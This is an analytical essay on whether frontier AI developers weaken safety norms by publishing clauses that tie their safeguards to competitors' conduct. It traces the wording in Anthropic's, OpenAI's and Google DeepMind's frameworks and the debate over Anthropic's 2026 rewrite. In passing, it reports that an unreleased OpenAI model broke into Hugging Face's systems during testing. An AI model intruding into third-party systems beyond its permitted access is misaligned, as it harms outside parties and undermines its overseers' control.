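# Does Announcing Conditional Restraint Weaken AI Safety Norms?

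## What competitor-conditional safety clauses say

A safety framework is an AI company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and which safeguards it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated a framework in 2025. The best known come from frontier developers, the companies whose models are among the most capable, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

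Most frameworks use if-then rules. For instance, if tests suggest that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer must filter dangerous requests, limit who gets access, and protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The companies wrote these rules for themselves, and most remain voluntary, though some are now backed by law. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a breach is still unclear.

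Several frameworks contain a competitor-conditional clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. A relaxation clause lets the developer lower its safeguards if a competitor operates without comparable ones. A matching-up clause commits the developer to stronger safeguards if competitors adopt them. Some developers also state an unconditional floor, the safeguards they will keep whatever anyone else does. Critics argue that publishing a relaxation clause weakens the restraint it qualifies, while defenders consider it an honest account of what a company in a race can promise. Much of that disagreement depends on the wording, which has changed several times since 2023.

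### Why a developer would watch its rivals

Safeguards take time and money. The monitoring that OpenAI made mandatory for its most capable training runs in 2026 requires roughly 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A rival that skips such safeguards can release sooner. Everyone benefits from a developer's restraint, but the benefit shrinks if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without protections. Economists call this a collective action problem, because all developers would be better off if they all adopted safeguards, yet each has a reason to leave that to the others.

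Anthropic based the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on the concern that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In the table, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep or relax their safeguards. A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters for now.

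| | B keeps safeguards | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B keeps its safeguards, developer A gets 4 by relaxing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by relaxing and 0 by keeping. A therefore does better by relaxing either way, and so does B, so both relax and get 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping their safeguards. This is the prisoner's dilemma. When the developers play it only once, a promise to hold back as long as the other does gives little assurance, because each still does better by relaxing.

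Relaxing alone may be less attractive than the table assumes, because a developer that drops its safeguards may lose customers and staff, and it shares in any catastrophe it causes. Suppose that relaxing alone brings 2 instead of 4. Each developer then does best by matching its rival's choice, a situation game theorists call an assurance game. If A assigns probability *p* to B keeping its safeguards, A expects 3*p* from keeping its own and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from relaxing, so it keeps them if *p* is above one half. Anthropic's worry about falling behind implies that keeping safeguards alone brings less than 0. If it brings −2, A keeps its safeguards only if *p* is above three quarters.

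In reality, there are more than two developers, they face the choice again with each new model, and they can't see one another's safeguards well. But the assurance game isolates the central point in the dispute about clauses, which is that a developer's actions depend on what it expects the others to do. A published policy is one of the few things the others can use to predict what a developer will do.

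The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), built a theory of social norms on expectations of this sort. On her account, a social norm is a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others think they ought to follow it. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

A developer that publishes a competitor-conditional clause presents itself as a conditional cooperator, at least for the safeguards the clause covers. A conditional cooperator makes a sacrifice for the common good only if enough others do. For example, people at a bus stop queue because others are waiting their turn and would think badly of anyone who did not. If several people push to the front, the empirical expectation that others will wait collapses. Many who would gladly have waited then start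 pushing too, although everyone may still think that pushing is wrong. Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from personal moral rules, which people follow regardless of what they expect of others.

### From an emergency exception to a competitor clause, 2023–2025

The earliest exception, in Anthropic's 2023 policy, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that "imminent global catastrophe" was likely unless someone stopped it, and AI itself would help with the defence. The exception had little to do with market competition, since a rival that tested less carefully or released sooner would not have met that description.

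METR, the non-profit that first proposed responsible scaling policies as a general scheme, suggested an escape clause in 2023 that was aimed more at ordinary competition. Holden Karnofsky took up the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Both worried that a voluntary policy would slow careful companies while others rushed ahead. Their remedy, in outline, was to let a developer exceed its own limits if that happened, provided it did so openly and raised the alarm. Karnofsky later led the work on the third version of Anthropic's policy.

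Anthropic widened its exception in the second version of its policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024. The exception now applied if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It no longer required a bad actor or a looming catastrophe. Anthropic's new justification was that it might lower its required safeguards in such a case because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". This is an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already cause, rather than from its total risk. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

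This clause appeared in a footnote, but as Williams and Freund observe, it made every commitment in the policy conditional in principle.

OpenAI gave its clause a section of its own. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open new ones. Under the heading "Marginal risk", OpenAI considers a rival that releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists four conditions:

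- OpenAI first confirms rigorously that the risk landscape has actually changed.
- It acknowledges publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards at a level more protective than the other developer's.

The full text adds that OpenAI will share information to back up the last of these, and gives the reason for it: "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

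OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's second version in one respect, because OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has happened, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast. The other conditions are weaker than they first appear. OpenAI's safeguards must be "more protective than the other AI developer," a standard that varies with the rival's safeguards and requires little if the rival has almost none. The limit on overall risk is firmer, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself, after the rival's model has already raised the baseline.

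OpenAI's framework also takes competitors into account, less conspicuously, in ordinary release decisions. Before each covered release, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, and any public evidence of how those companies safeguard them. The four conditions govern formal adjustments of requirements. The passage on these ordinary judgements does not require OpenAI to announce how much weight the baseline received.

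Google DeepMind followed in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI, this version allows the company to justify releasing a model partly by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. They found no such provision in version 2.0. The provision is looser in form than OpenAI's clause because it is a way of weighing risk in deployment decisions and has no separate procedure for lowering a safeguard.

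Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI compared 12 frameworks and found that several measure risk against competitors or make safeguards depend on them. Google DeepMind assesses capabilities relative to "widely available" models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a capability that a rival's model already offers may not count. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such clauses make the standards interdependent. If one developer lowers its safeguards, the baseline for the others falls too. They report concern among researchers that this could weaken standards collectively. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Their evidence is the text of the policies, so it shows that the dependence is written into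 them but not whether any developer has acted on it.

### Anthropic's third version, scenario by scenario

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry and "cannot commit to following" alone. The unconditional commitments include its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons: classifiers that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and security controls. Anthropic also promises regular public Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public but not as hard commitments.

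Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors", falls between the floor and the recommendations. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, it covers three scenarios.

If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as much as necessary to get one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

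**Competitors have strong safety measures.** This scenario applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to having one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall risk reduction, as far as it can judge it, and will again delay if necessary. This commitment to match stronger safety measures has some force, but because the condition covers all these competitors, a single careless company near the frontier is enough to stop it from applying.

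**General upleveling.** If a competitor introduces a safeguard significantly better than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to reach the same standard. One such competitor is enough, and the model need not be highly capable. But the promise is weaker, since Anthropic will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither of the two scenarios that can force a delay applies until a model is "highly capable," and the bar for that is high. Since July, a model qualifies if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of the automation of AI research. For the acceleration test, Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate of progress. It specified in July that a constant or slowing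 overall rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

None of the three scenarios covers a close race in which at least one serious rival is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy. In that situation, the appendix requires the company only to adopt feasible improvements from others. But since version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, the policy has made clear that the company may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, though this does not commit it to pausing.

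Appendix A contains no relaxation clause, but marginal risk still appears elsewhere in the policy. Williams and Freund note that the Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, and that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report if a decision to go ahead is based partly on marginal risk.

### The change of default

The second version already had an escape clause in a footnote, and the new policy moved that condition to the main text. Williams and Freund agree that the condition became more prominent, but they also identify a change in the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high level of safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new one, it begins with a lower level and raises it only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. Their main example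 is protecting model weights against theft by states, which the old policy promised for more capable future models and the new one includes only among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

Comparing the two versions by what Anthropic knows about its rivals shows where the default matters. The entries for the third version omit the duty to copy affordable improvements. That version's two delay commitments apply only to highly capable models.

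| What Anthropic knows | Second version (2024) | Third version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its required safeguards | Keeps the floor; more is optional |
| Too little to tell | Keeps its required safeguards | Keeps the floor; more is optional |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Keeps its required safeguards | Matches or exceeds theirs, delaying if necessary |
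| No rival is close | Keeps its required safeguards | Contains catastrophic risk, delaying if necessary |

The versions differ most when there is little evidence about rivals. Under the old wording, someone inside Anthropic had to show that a rival was careless before the company could relax, whereas now someone has to show that the rivals are careful before the company must do more. Anthropic expects that "in many cases" it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies, so the second row of the table may well describe the usual situation.

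### Which clauses stand in December 2026

In Anthropic's policy, Appendix A has replaced the emergency exception of 2023 and the broader footnote of 2024. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the July wording may not last long. It is uncertain whether Google DeepMind has kept the provision in version 3.0 unchanged.

OpenAI's position is less settled. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. Constantin gives two causes, neither of which involves a competitor's weak safeguards. OpenAI's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed the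 Critical rating using the existing framework. At the end of September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework for its newer practice of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about the risk of a system. No finished replacement for the Preparedness Framework appears to have been published by early December, so the clause of April 2025 seems to stand for now.

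The competitor-conditional clauses quoted above appear in voluntary documents. Anthropic and OpenAI now both meet their legal duties through separate ones. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under the California law and a summary of the one that the European Union's code of practice calls for, while the Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's own approach. In the legal document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk.

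## The case that announced conditions weaken the norm

A safety rule matters most when it is hard to follow, which for an AI developer is usually when a competitor has stopped following it. Critics of relaxation clauses object that these clauses make an exception for exactly this situation. In their view, a developer that publishes one tells its rivals that it expects them to cut corners and will do the same if they do. They also say the developer is offering public safety in return for its rivals' good behaviour and giving the next company a ready justification for doing less. If the critics are right, a clause can do damage even if the developer never invokes it.

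OpenAI faced this objection within a day of publishing its clause in April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), a Fortune article, collected the reactions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the company, thought the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. He said OpenAI was signalling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone" and that competitive pressure really governed its decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", but he was talking about the race to build AI that could replace humans and did not examine the clause itself.

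The article also reported complaints unrelated to competitors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, and several people criticized it for no longer treating mass persuasion as a core risk. Some experts praised the update for its clearer risk categories.

### Three claims that can come apart

The objection combines three claims. The expectation claim is that a relaxation clause leads rivals to expect the developer that announced it to relax. The trade claim is that the clause turns a duty to the public into part of a bargain with competitors. The excuse claim is that the clause gives other developers a justification for relaxing that they would otherwise lack.

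The assurance game from the previous section can show how these differ. There, a developer that gave its rival a probability *p* of keeping its safeguards expected 3*p* from keeping its own and 1 + *p* from relaxing them. Now let *d* be the value a developer places on keeping its safeguards simply because it thinks it ought to, and *e* the criticism it avoids if it has a good excuse for relaxing. It keeps its safeguards if

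3*p* + *d* > 1 + *p* + *e*, which is the same as *p* > (1 + *e* − *d*)/2.

With no sense of duty and no excuse, *p* must exceed one half. If the expectation claim is true, publishing a clause lowers *p*, the rivals' confidence in the author. If the trade claim is true, it lowers *d*, the sense of duty, starting inside the company that wrote the clause. If the excuse claim is true, it raises *e*, the value of the excuse, for everyone else. An excuse worth half a point raises the threshold from one half to three quarters, even if nobody's expectations change. But a developer with no excuse and a sense of duty worth more than one point will not relax, whatever it expects its rival to do.

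Each of these changes could happen without the others. If rivals had always assumed that OpenAI would drop expensive safeguards under pressure, they would learn nothing from the clause, but OpenAI's own engineers might still come to see safeguards as a business cost. Or the clause might surprise rivals and make them trust OpenAI less, while everyone still believes that developers owe safeguards to the public and nobody cites the clause. A company that had already decided to relax its safeguards for commercial reasons could also quote the clause to a regulator without having learned anything from it or changed its view of its duties.

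### Does a clause announce defection?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) provides some textual support for the expectation claim. The paper sorts the framework's provisions by strength, from allowing an action, to encouraging or requesting it, to demanding it. It concludes that the framework allows OpenAI's chief executive to deploy very dangerous systems, "especially if" other developers do so. It also notes that the framework treats competition only as a reason to be more tolerant of such deployments. A rival could reasonably infer from this which way OpenAI expects the industry to move. The inference is not very strong, however, because a company can always do more than its policy requires and needs the policy's permission only to do less.

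The same analysis gives a reason to doubt that the clause changed anyone's expectations much. Under the framework, the chief executive can reject the internal Safety Advisory Group's recommendations or decide without it, although the board may reverse the decision. Anyone who had read those provisions already knew that OpenAI's leadership could relax safeguards for reasons unrelated to competitors. The claim about changed expectations concerns other developers, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what the framework means for those developers.

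Anthropic's experience suggests that a clause can also go largely unnoticed. According to Williams and Freund, many people took the company's commitment to pause as binding despite the October 2024 footnote. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. A footnote that most readers overlooked can hardly have lowered their expectations, although policy staff at rival companies may have read it more carefully.

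Defenders can answer the claim about expectations by arguing that competition makes defection likely whether or not anyone writes that possibility down. A clause may even lead rivals to expect more restraint, if they had assumed that its author would relax without conditions.

### Restraint as one side of a trade

Critics dislike the kind of reasoning an Anthropic executive gave TIME. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Google DeepMind had similarly written in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) records that the company removed that sentence in September.

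Engineers, by contrast, work under a safety rule with no exception for what rival firms do. The first canon of the US National Society of Professional Engineers' (NSPE) *Code of Ethics for Engineers* requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". NICET's *Code of Conduct* for engineering technicians has the same canon word for word. Under the NSPE code, an engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that fall short of engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. An engineer who learns that a colleague or competitor has broken the code must report it, and nothing in the code permits the engineer to break it in response.

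One reason to write a duty without exceptions is to keep certain arguments out of the discussion. A client who wants a cheaper beam gains nothing by telling the engineer that the firm across town would approve it, because that fact is irrelevant under the code. If the code allowed engineers to match the standards of local competitors, the same fact would become the client's best argument, and clients would look for firms with lower standards. The engineer would have to investigate what the other firm had approved, and would sometimes get it wrong in the client's favour.

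An exception for competition is also much broader than an exception for emergencies. Engineers are tempted to approve a bad design mainly when another firm would approve it, since otherwise the client has nowhere else to go. A duty that gives way in that case still applies in all the others, but it is rarely needed there. Once the exception is announced, the duty loses force because everyone knows in advance how much competitive pressure will suspend it.

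"They did it first" is a poor defence in professional ethics because the duty is owed to the public, not to other professionals. If two companies agree to share costs and one stops paying, the other may usually stop too, because each owed its payment to the other. But an engineer owes a duty to the people who will use the bridge. They haven't waived it because another engineer built an unsafe bridge, and a second unsafe bridge would put more of them in danger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

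Engineers compete for work too, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) once tried to limit that competition by prohibiting competitive bidding in its code. The society defended the ban in court by arguing that bidding on price would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that the ban violated antitrust law, and the society had to withdraw it. The duty to put public safety first remained, with no exception for engineers who lose work to a cheaper rival.

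The comparison with engineering has limits. The code binds individual engineers, as a note at its end makes clear, whereas a safety framework is a company's policy. Notifying the authorities also helps only if one of them has the power to act. The most important difference is how the harm comes about. A well-built bridge protects the people on it however badly other firms build theirs, but a developer's safeguards against misuse may protect very few people if a would-be attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Similar reasoning appears in biosecurity, where Williams and colleagues note that one more laboratory working on a virus that several others already study may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories are strictly regulated.

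Accidents fit the bridge analogy better. A model that gives dangerous health advice harms its own users, and the number of people harmed is likely to grow with the number of users, whatever other companies release. The argument from professional duty is therefore strong for accidents and weaker for misuse, where people can use a rival's model instead. OpenAI's clause covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, so the argument is weaker for much of what it covers.

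Even there, an unconditional refusal can do some good by alerting others. Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic had paused, it would have credibly signaled that it considered the risks serious, and might have prompted action on the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a report that finds the risk unacceptable and justifies deployment anyway.

The best short answer to the trade claim is that a duty to protect the public is a duty to reduce danger to it. If a rival's conduct has made a safeguard useless, dropping it doesn't necessarily mean the developer is treating the duty as something to trade.

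### An excuse for the next company

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, took a more favourable view of OpenAI's clause than Marcus. He grants in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the clause could create good incentives, provided everyone agrees on what counts as a dangerous capability. A company would know that it had less to gain from being the first to release a reckless model, because its competitors could then follow. The public acknowledgement that the clause requires would also draw attention to that company's behaviour.

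His main worry is that the clause is "easy to use" as an excuse when it does not apply, for example when the careless competitor is well behind. He also suspects that keeping the precautions would often be in OpenAI's own interest. He argues that reckless behavior by Meta, xAI or DeepSeek does not make such behavior a good idea for OpenAI. He would require OpenAI to name the competitor and explain exactly what it was doing wrong. He would also have a trusted third party, or something similar, confirm that OpenAI's model was no more capable than the competitor's and that its protections included all of the competitor's and more.

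This last suggestion addresses a weakness in OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 10, and companies A and B, which have the same clause, both score 8. Each sees only part of the other's safeguards and scores them 2 points too low. A believes B is at 6 and drops to 7. B then believes A is at 5 and drops to 6, so A drops to 5. Both keep lowering their safeguards, each sincerely believing it is the more careful of the two. OpenAI's limit on overall risk should interrupt this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is within that limit. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the clause as an "escape hatch" and proposes that outside evaluators decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

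A company using such a clause could plausibly misjudge a rival's model and safeguards, because it has to assess them from outside. The rival may keep some safeguards confidential, and others are hard to detect from the model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely required them. A company that wants to relax its commitments also has little reason to correct a mistake that allows it to do so.

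Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. They describe how standards could then erode, either because one defector causes many companies to relax at once or because small increases in risk accumulate unnoticed. As a hypothetical example, if six companies each raise overall risk by 5% from the level the previous company left, and each considers its own increase too small to matter, the risk will be about 80% higher after two rounds.

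The concern about Anthropic's third version is somewhat different, because Appendix A contains no relaxation clause. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the whole change of policy "as an excuse to weaken their commitments". Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. If Anthropic now considers its earlier commitments unrealistic, others could say the same of theirs, especially commitments to pause, without adding anything like the Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in return. The excuse here is a leading company's retreat, and a competitor could use it just as well if Anthropic had never mentioned competitors.

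Karnofsky hopes that other companies will make similar changes, which he thinks would reduce risk. Williams and Freund fear that companies will copy only the relaxation. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was better off admitting that it would not keep its old commitments. But in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he argues that a company must still answer for breaking a promise, and for having made one that it was bound to break, even if breaking it was the right decision.

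The simplest reply to the claim that announced conditions give companies an excuse to relax their restraint is that companies rarely lack excuses. A developer that wants to relax can point to what its rivals do, and strict public conditions may make a weak excuse easier to recognise.

### What evidence would support each claim

The expectation claim is true only if the clause makes rivals less confident that the author will keep its safeguards. The best evidence would be rivals' internal forecasts or planning documents from before and after publication. If rivals already expected the author to relax its safeguards, their forecasts should barely change. Public reactions are harder to interpret because OpenAI changed several other things on the same day.

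The trade claim holds only if people at the company start to reason differently. When someone proposed dropping a safeguard, colleagues would discuss what competitors are doing instead of who might get hurt. The clearest sign would be a company relaxing protections against accidents to its own users because a rival had done so, since it could not argue that those accidents would happen anyway. If the company relaxed only the safeguards that a rival's model had made useless, that would look more like the judgement that defenders describe.

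Evidence for the excuse claim would have to show that regulators, customers or staff treated a company that quoted a competitor's clause more leniently than one that relaxed without such a precedent, or that the company dropped a safeguard it had previously kept for fear of criticism. Quoting the clause is not enough, because the company might have relaxed anyway. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Four companies under the same commercial pressure might have done that without needing an excuse from one another, so this general retreat does not prove the claim.

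## The case for stating conditions openly

Defenders of competitor-conditional clauses can grant that commercial pressure will sometimes make a developer drop its safeguards, but they see several advantages in admitting this openly. People who rely on a safety framework learn what the company will really do (honesty). A rival gains less by relaxing its safeguards first if it expects others to follow (deterrence). A cautious rival learns that others will match its restraint (assurance).

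Honesty matters to everyone who plans around a framework, including regulators and the developer's own staff, whereas deterrence and assurance concern only competitors. Honesty became the main issue when Anthropic published the third version of its framework in February 2026.

### Promises that would not survive a race

An unconditional promise is worth more than a conditional one if the developer keeps it. But if the developer would break it once a rival pulled ahead, the promise can do harm long before anyone finds out. A legislator may decide that a law is unnecessary because the leading developer has promised to stop at the dangerous point. A researcher may take a job there for the same reason. Both might have chosen differently had they known about the unstated condition, and the legislator may not get another chance to pass the law.

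Karnofsky argued along these lines in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his explanation of the change he had led. He did not believe that a voluntary policy would make any frontier developer slow down significantly, so he saw little harm in admitting it. Regulators might conclude that the companies' statements about safety were empty, or that they could not leave safety to the companies. He thought there was truth in both conclusions and did not want Anthropic to keep a burdensome policy just to stop regulators from reaching them.

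In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company alone could hardly achieve the strictest safeguards, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

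Karnofsky also objected to the incentives the old policy created. If Anthropic had declared a model past one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required safeguards that he saw no plausible way to build in time, so the company would have had to pause, perhaps for years. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Anthropic itself decided whether a model had crossed them. Karnofsky does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track.

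Much was still open to this kind of reconsideration. Two weeks before the new version came out, Anthropic (2026) said on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It also published a report on the model's sabotage risk so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

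The evidence of pressure comes from an insider who wanted the policy changed, but the reasoning doesn't depend on his account. A company has a motive to avoid any conclusion about itself that would place a heavy burden on it. Competitor-conditional clauses create similar motives. A developer with a relaxation clause gains by finding a rival careless, and one with a matching-up clause saves money by finding its rivals' safety arguments weak. But a rival can protest if a competitor misjudges it, whereas few people outside Anthropic could have contradicted its assessment of an unreleased model.

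### What staff had said about the old policy

Even if Anthropic was being honest in February 2026, it may not have been honest before. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised this concern in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, so that it could not give in to temptation later. They said that, unlike vaguer assurances that Anthropic would not push AI capabilities forward, the policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. Some told him Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka thought such protection was unachievable and predicted that the company would change the requirement before it had to meet it.

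He cited an older exchange on the forum. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the document. After the policy changed, Hubinger stood by his reply. He wrote that the dispute had been about whether the policy had clear conditions, which it did, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. Habryka was not persuaded. He noted that he and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and that the market made no exception for a change of policy.

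Habryka illustrated his complaint with an imagined LessWrong user who worries that the site will pass on private messages. Habryka assures the user that the privacy policy rules this out. A week later he uses a sub-clause to change the policy, passes the messages on, and explains that he had only been describing the policy as it then stood. The user would rightly feel deceived.

Habryka did not object to conditional policies themselves. He wrote that if Anthropic had meant all along to hold back only if others did, it could have said so in the document. The most that staff had told him was that the company would revise the policy as it learned more. He also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. He exempted Karnofsky from the complaint because he had found Karnofsky's account consistent over the years.

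Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the change, agrees with the defenders of open conditions: "If your commitment is conditional on the actions of others, you should say that." He reads the 2024 footnote as presenting an exception for emergencies, which is very different from announcing that Anthropic would hold back only if every relevant developer did the same. He adds that if Anthropic went first hoping others would follow, stating the condition at the start would have given them more reason to do so.

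Some Anthropic employees accepted part of the criticism. Drake Thomas, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers the third version an improvement, but he concedes that the first version's wording and many colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments look much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement, including on his own part.

### Pausing, escaping or retreating openly

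Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done once it doubted that it could meet its own requirements. It could have kept the commitment and paused when required, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause in the footnote, but then it would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the commitment, explained why, and offered something in return, such as the Risk Reports. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, which Anthropic chose. They had never thought a pause likely, so they think Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to.

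Karnofsky had another reason not to wait and use the escape clause. He expected hardly anyone to react if Anthropic invoked it, because the evidence would be too ambiguous, although many people imagined that it would alarm the public and prompt governments to act. More than nine months after Anthropic had activated its stronger protections against biological misuse as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If Anthropic had invoked the clause in those circumstances, he thought, other developers would have learned that they could drop an inconvenient commitment without consequences.

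The comparison omits a fourth option, which matters more for the dispute about clauses. Anthropic could have kept its high default and moved the exception from the footnote to the first page. Karnofsky discusses a similar option, presenting the new policy as Anthropic's plan in case it ever used the exception. He grants that this would not obviously have been a mistake, but he worried that staff would have had two incompatible plans, one built around achievable goals and the other around safeguards that were out of reach.

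A company with more achievable requirements might not face that practical difficulty, but the temptation that Williams and Freund describe would remain. A developer has as much reason to call its added risk small when its relaxation clause is prominent as when it is in a footnote. Honesty therefore requires a developer to publish any condition it has, but it does not settle whether the developer should have a relaxation clause, since a modest unconditional floor can be just as honest.

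### Who had relied on the promise

Much of the anger in February was about what Anthropic had let people believe before then, which counts against hidden conditions. Habryka and Mowshowitz both knew that the company had reserved the right to change its policy, and both still accused it of breaking a promise. The footnote, which few people had noticed, did little to protect Anthropic from that charge.

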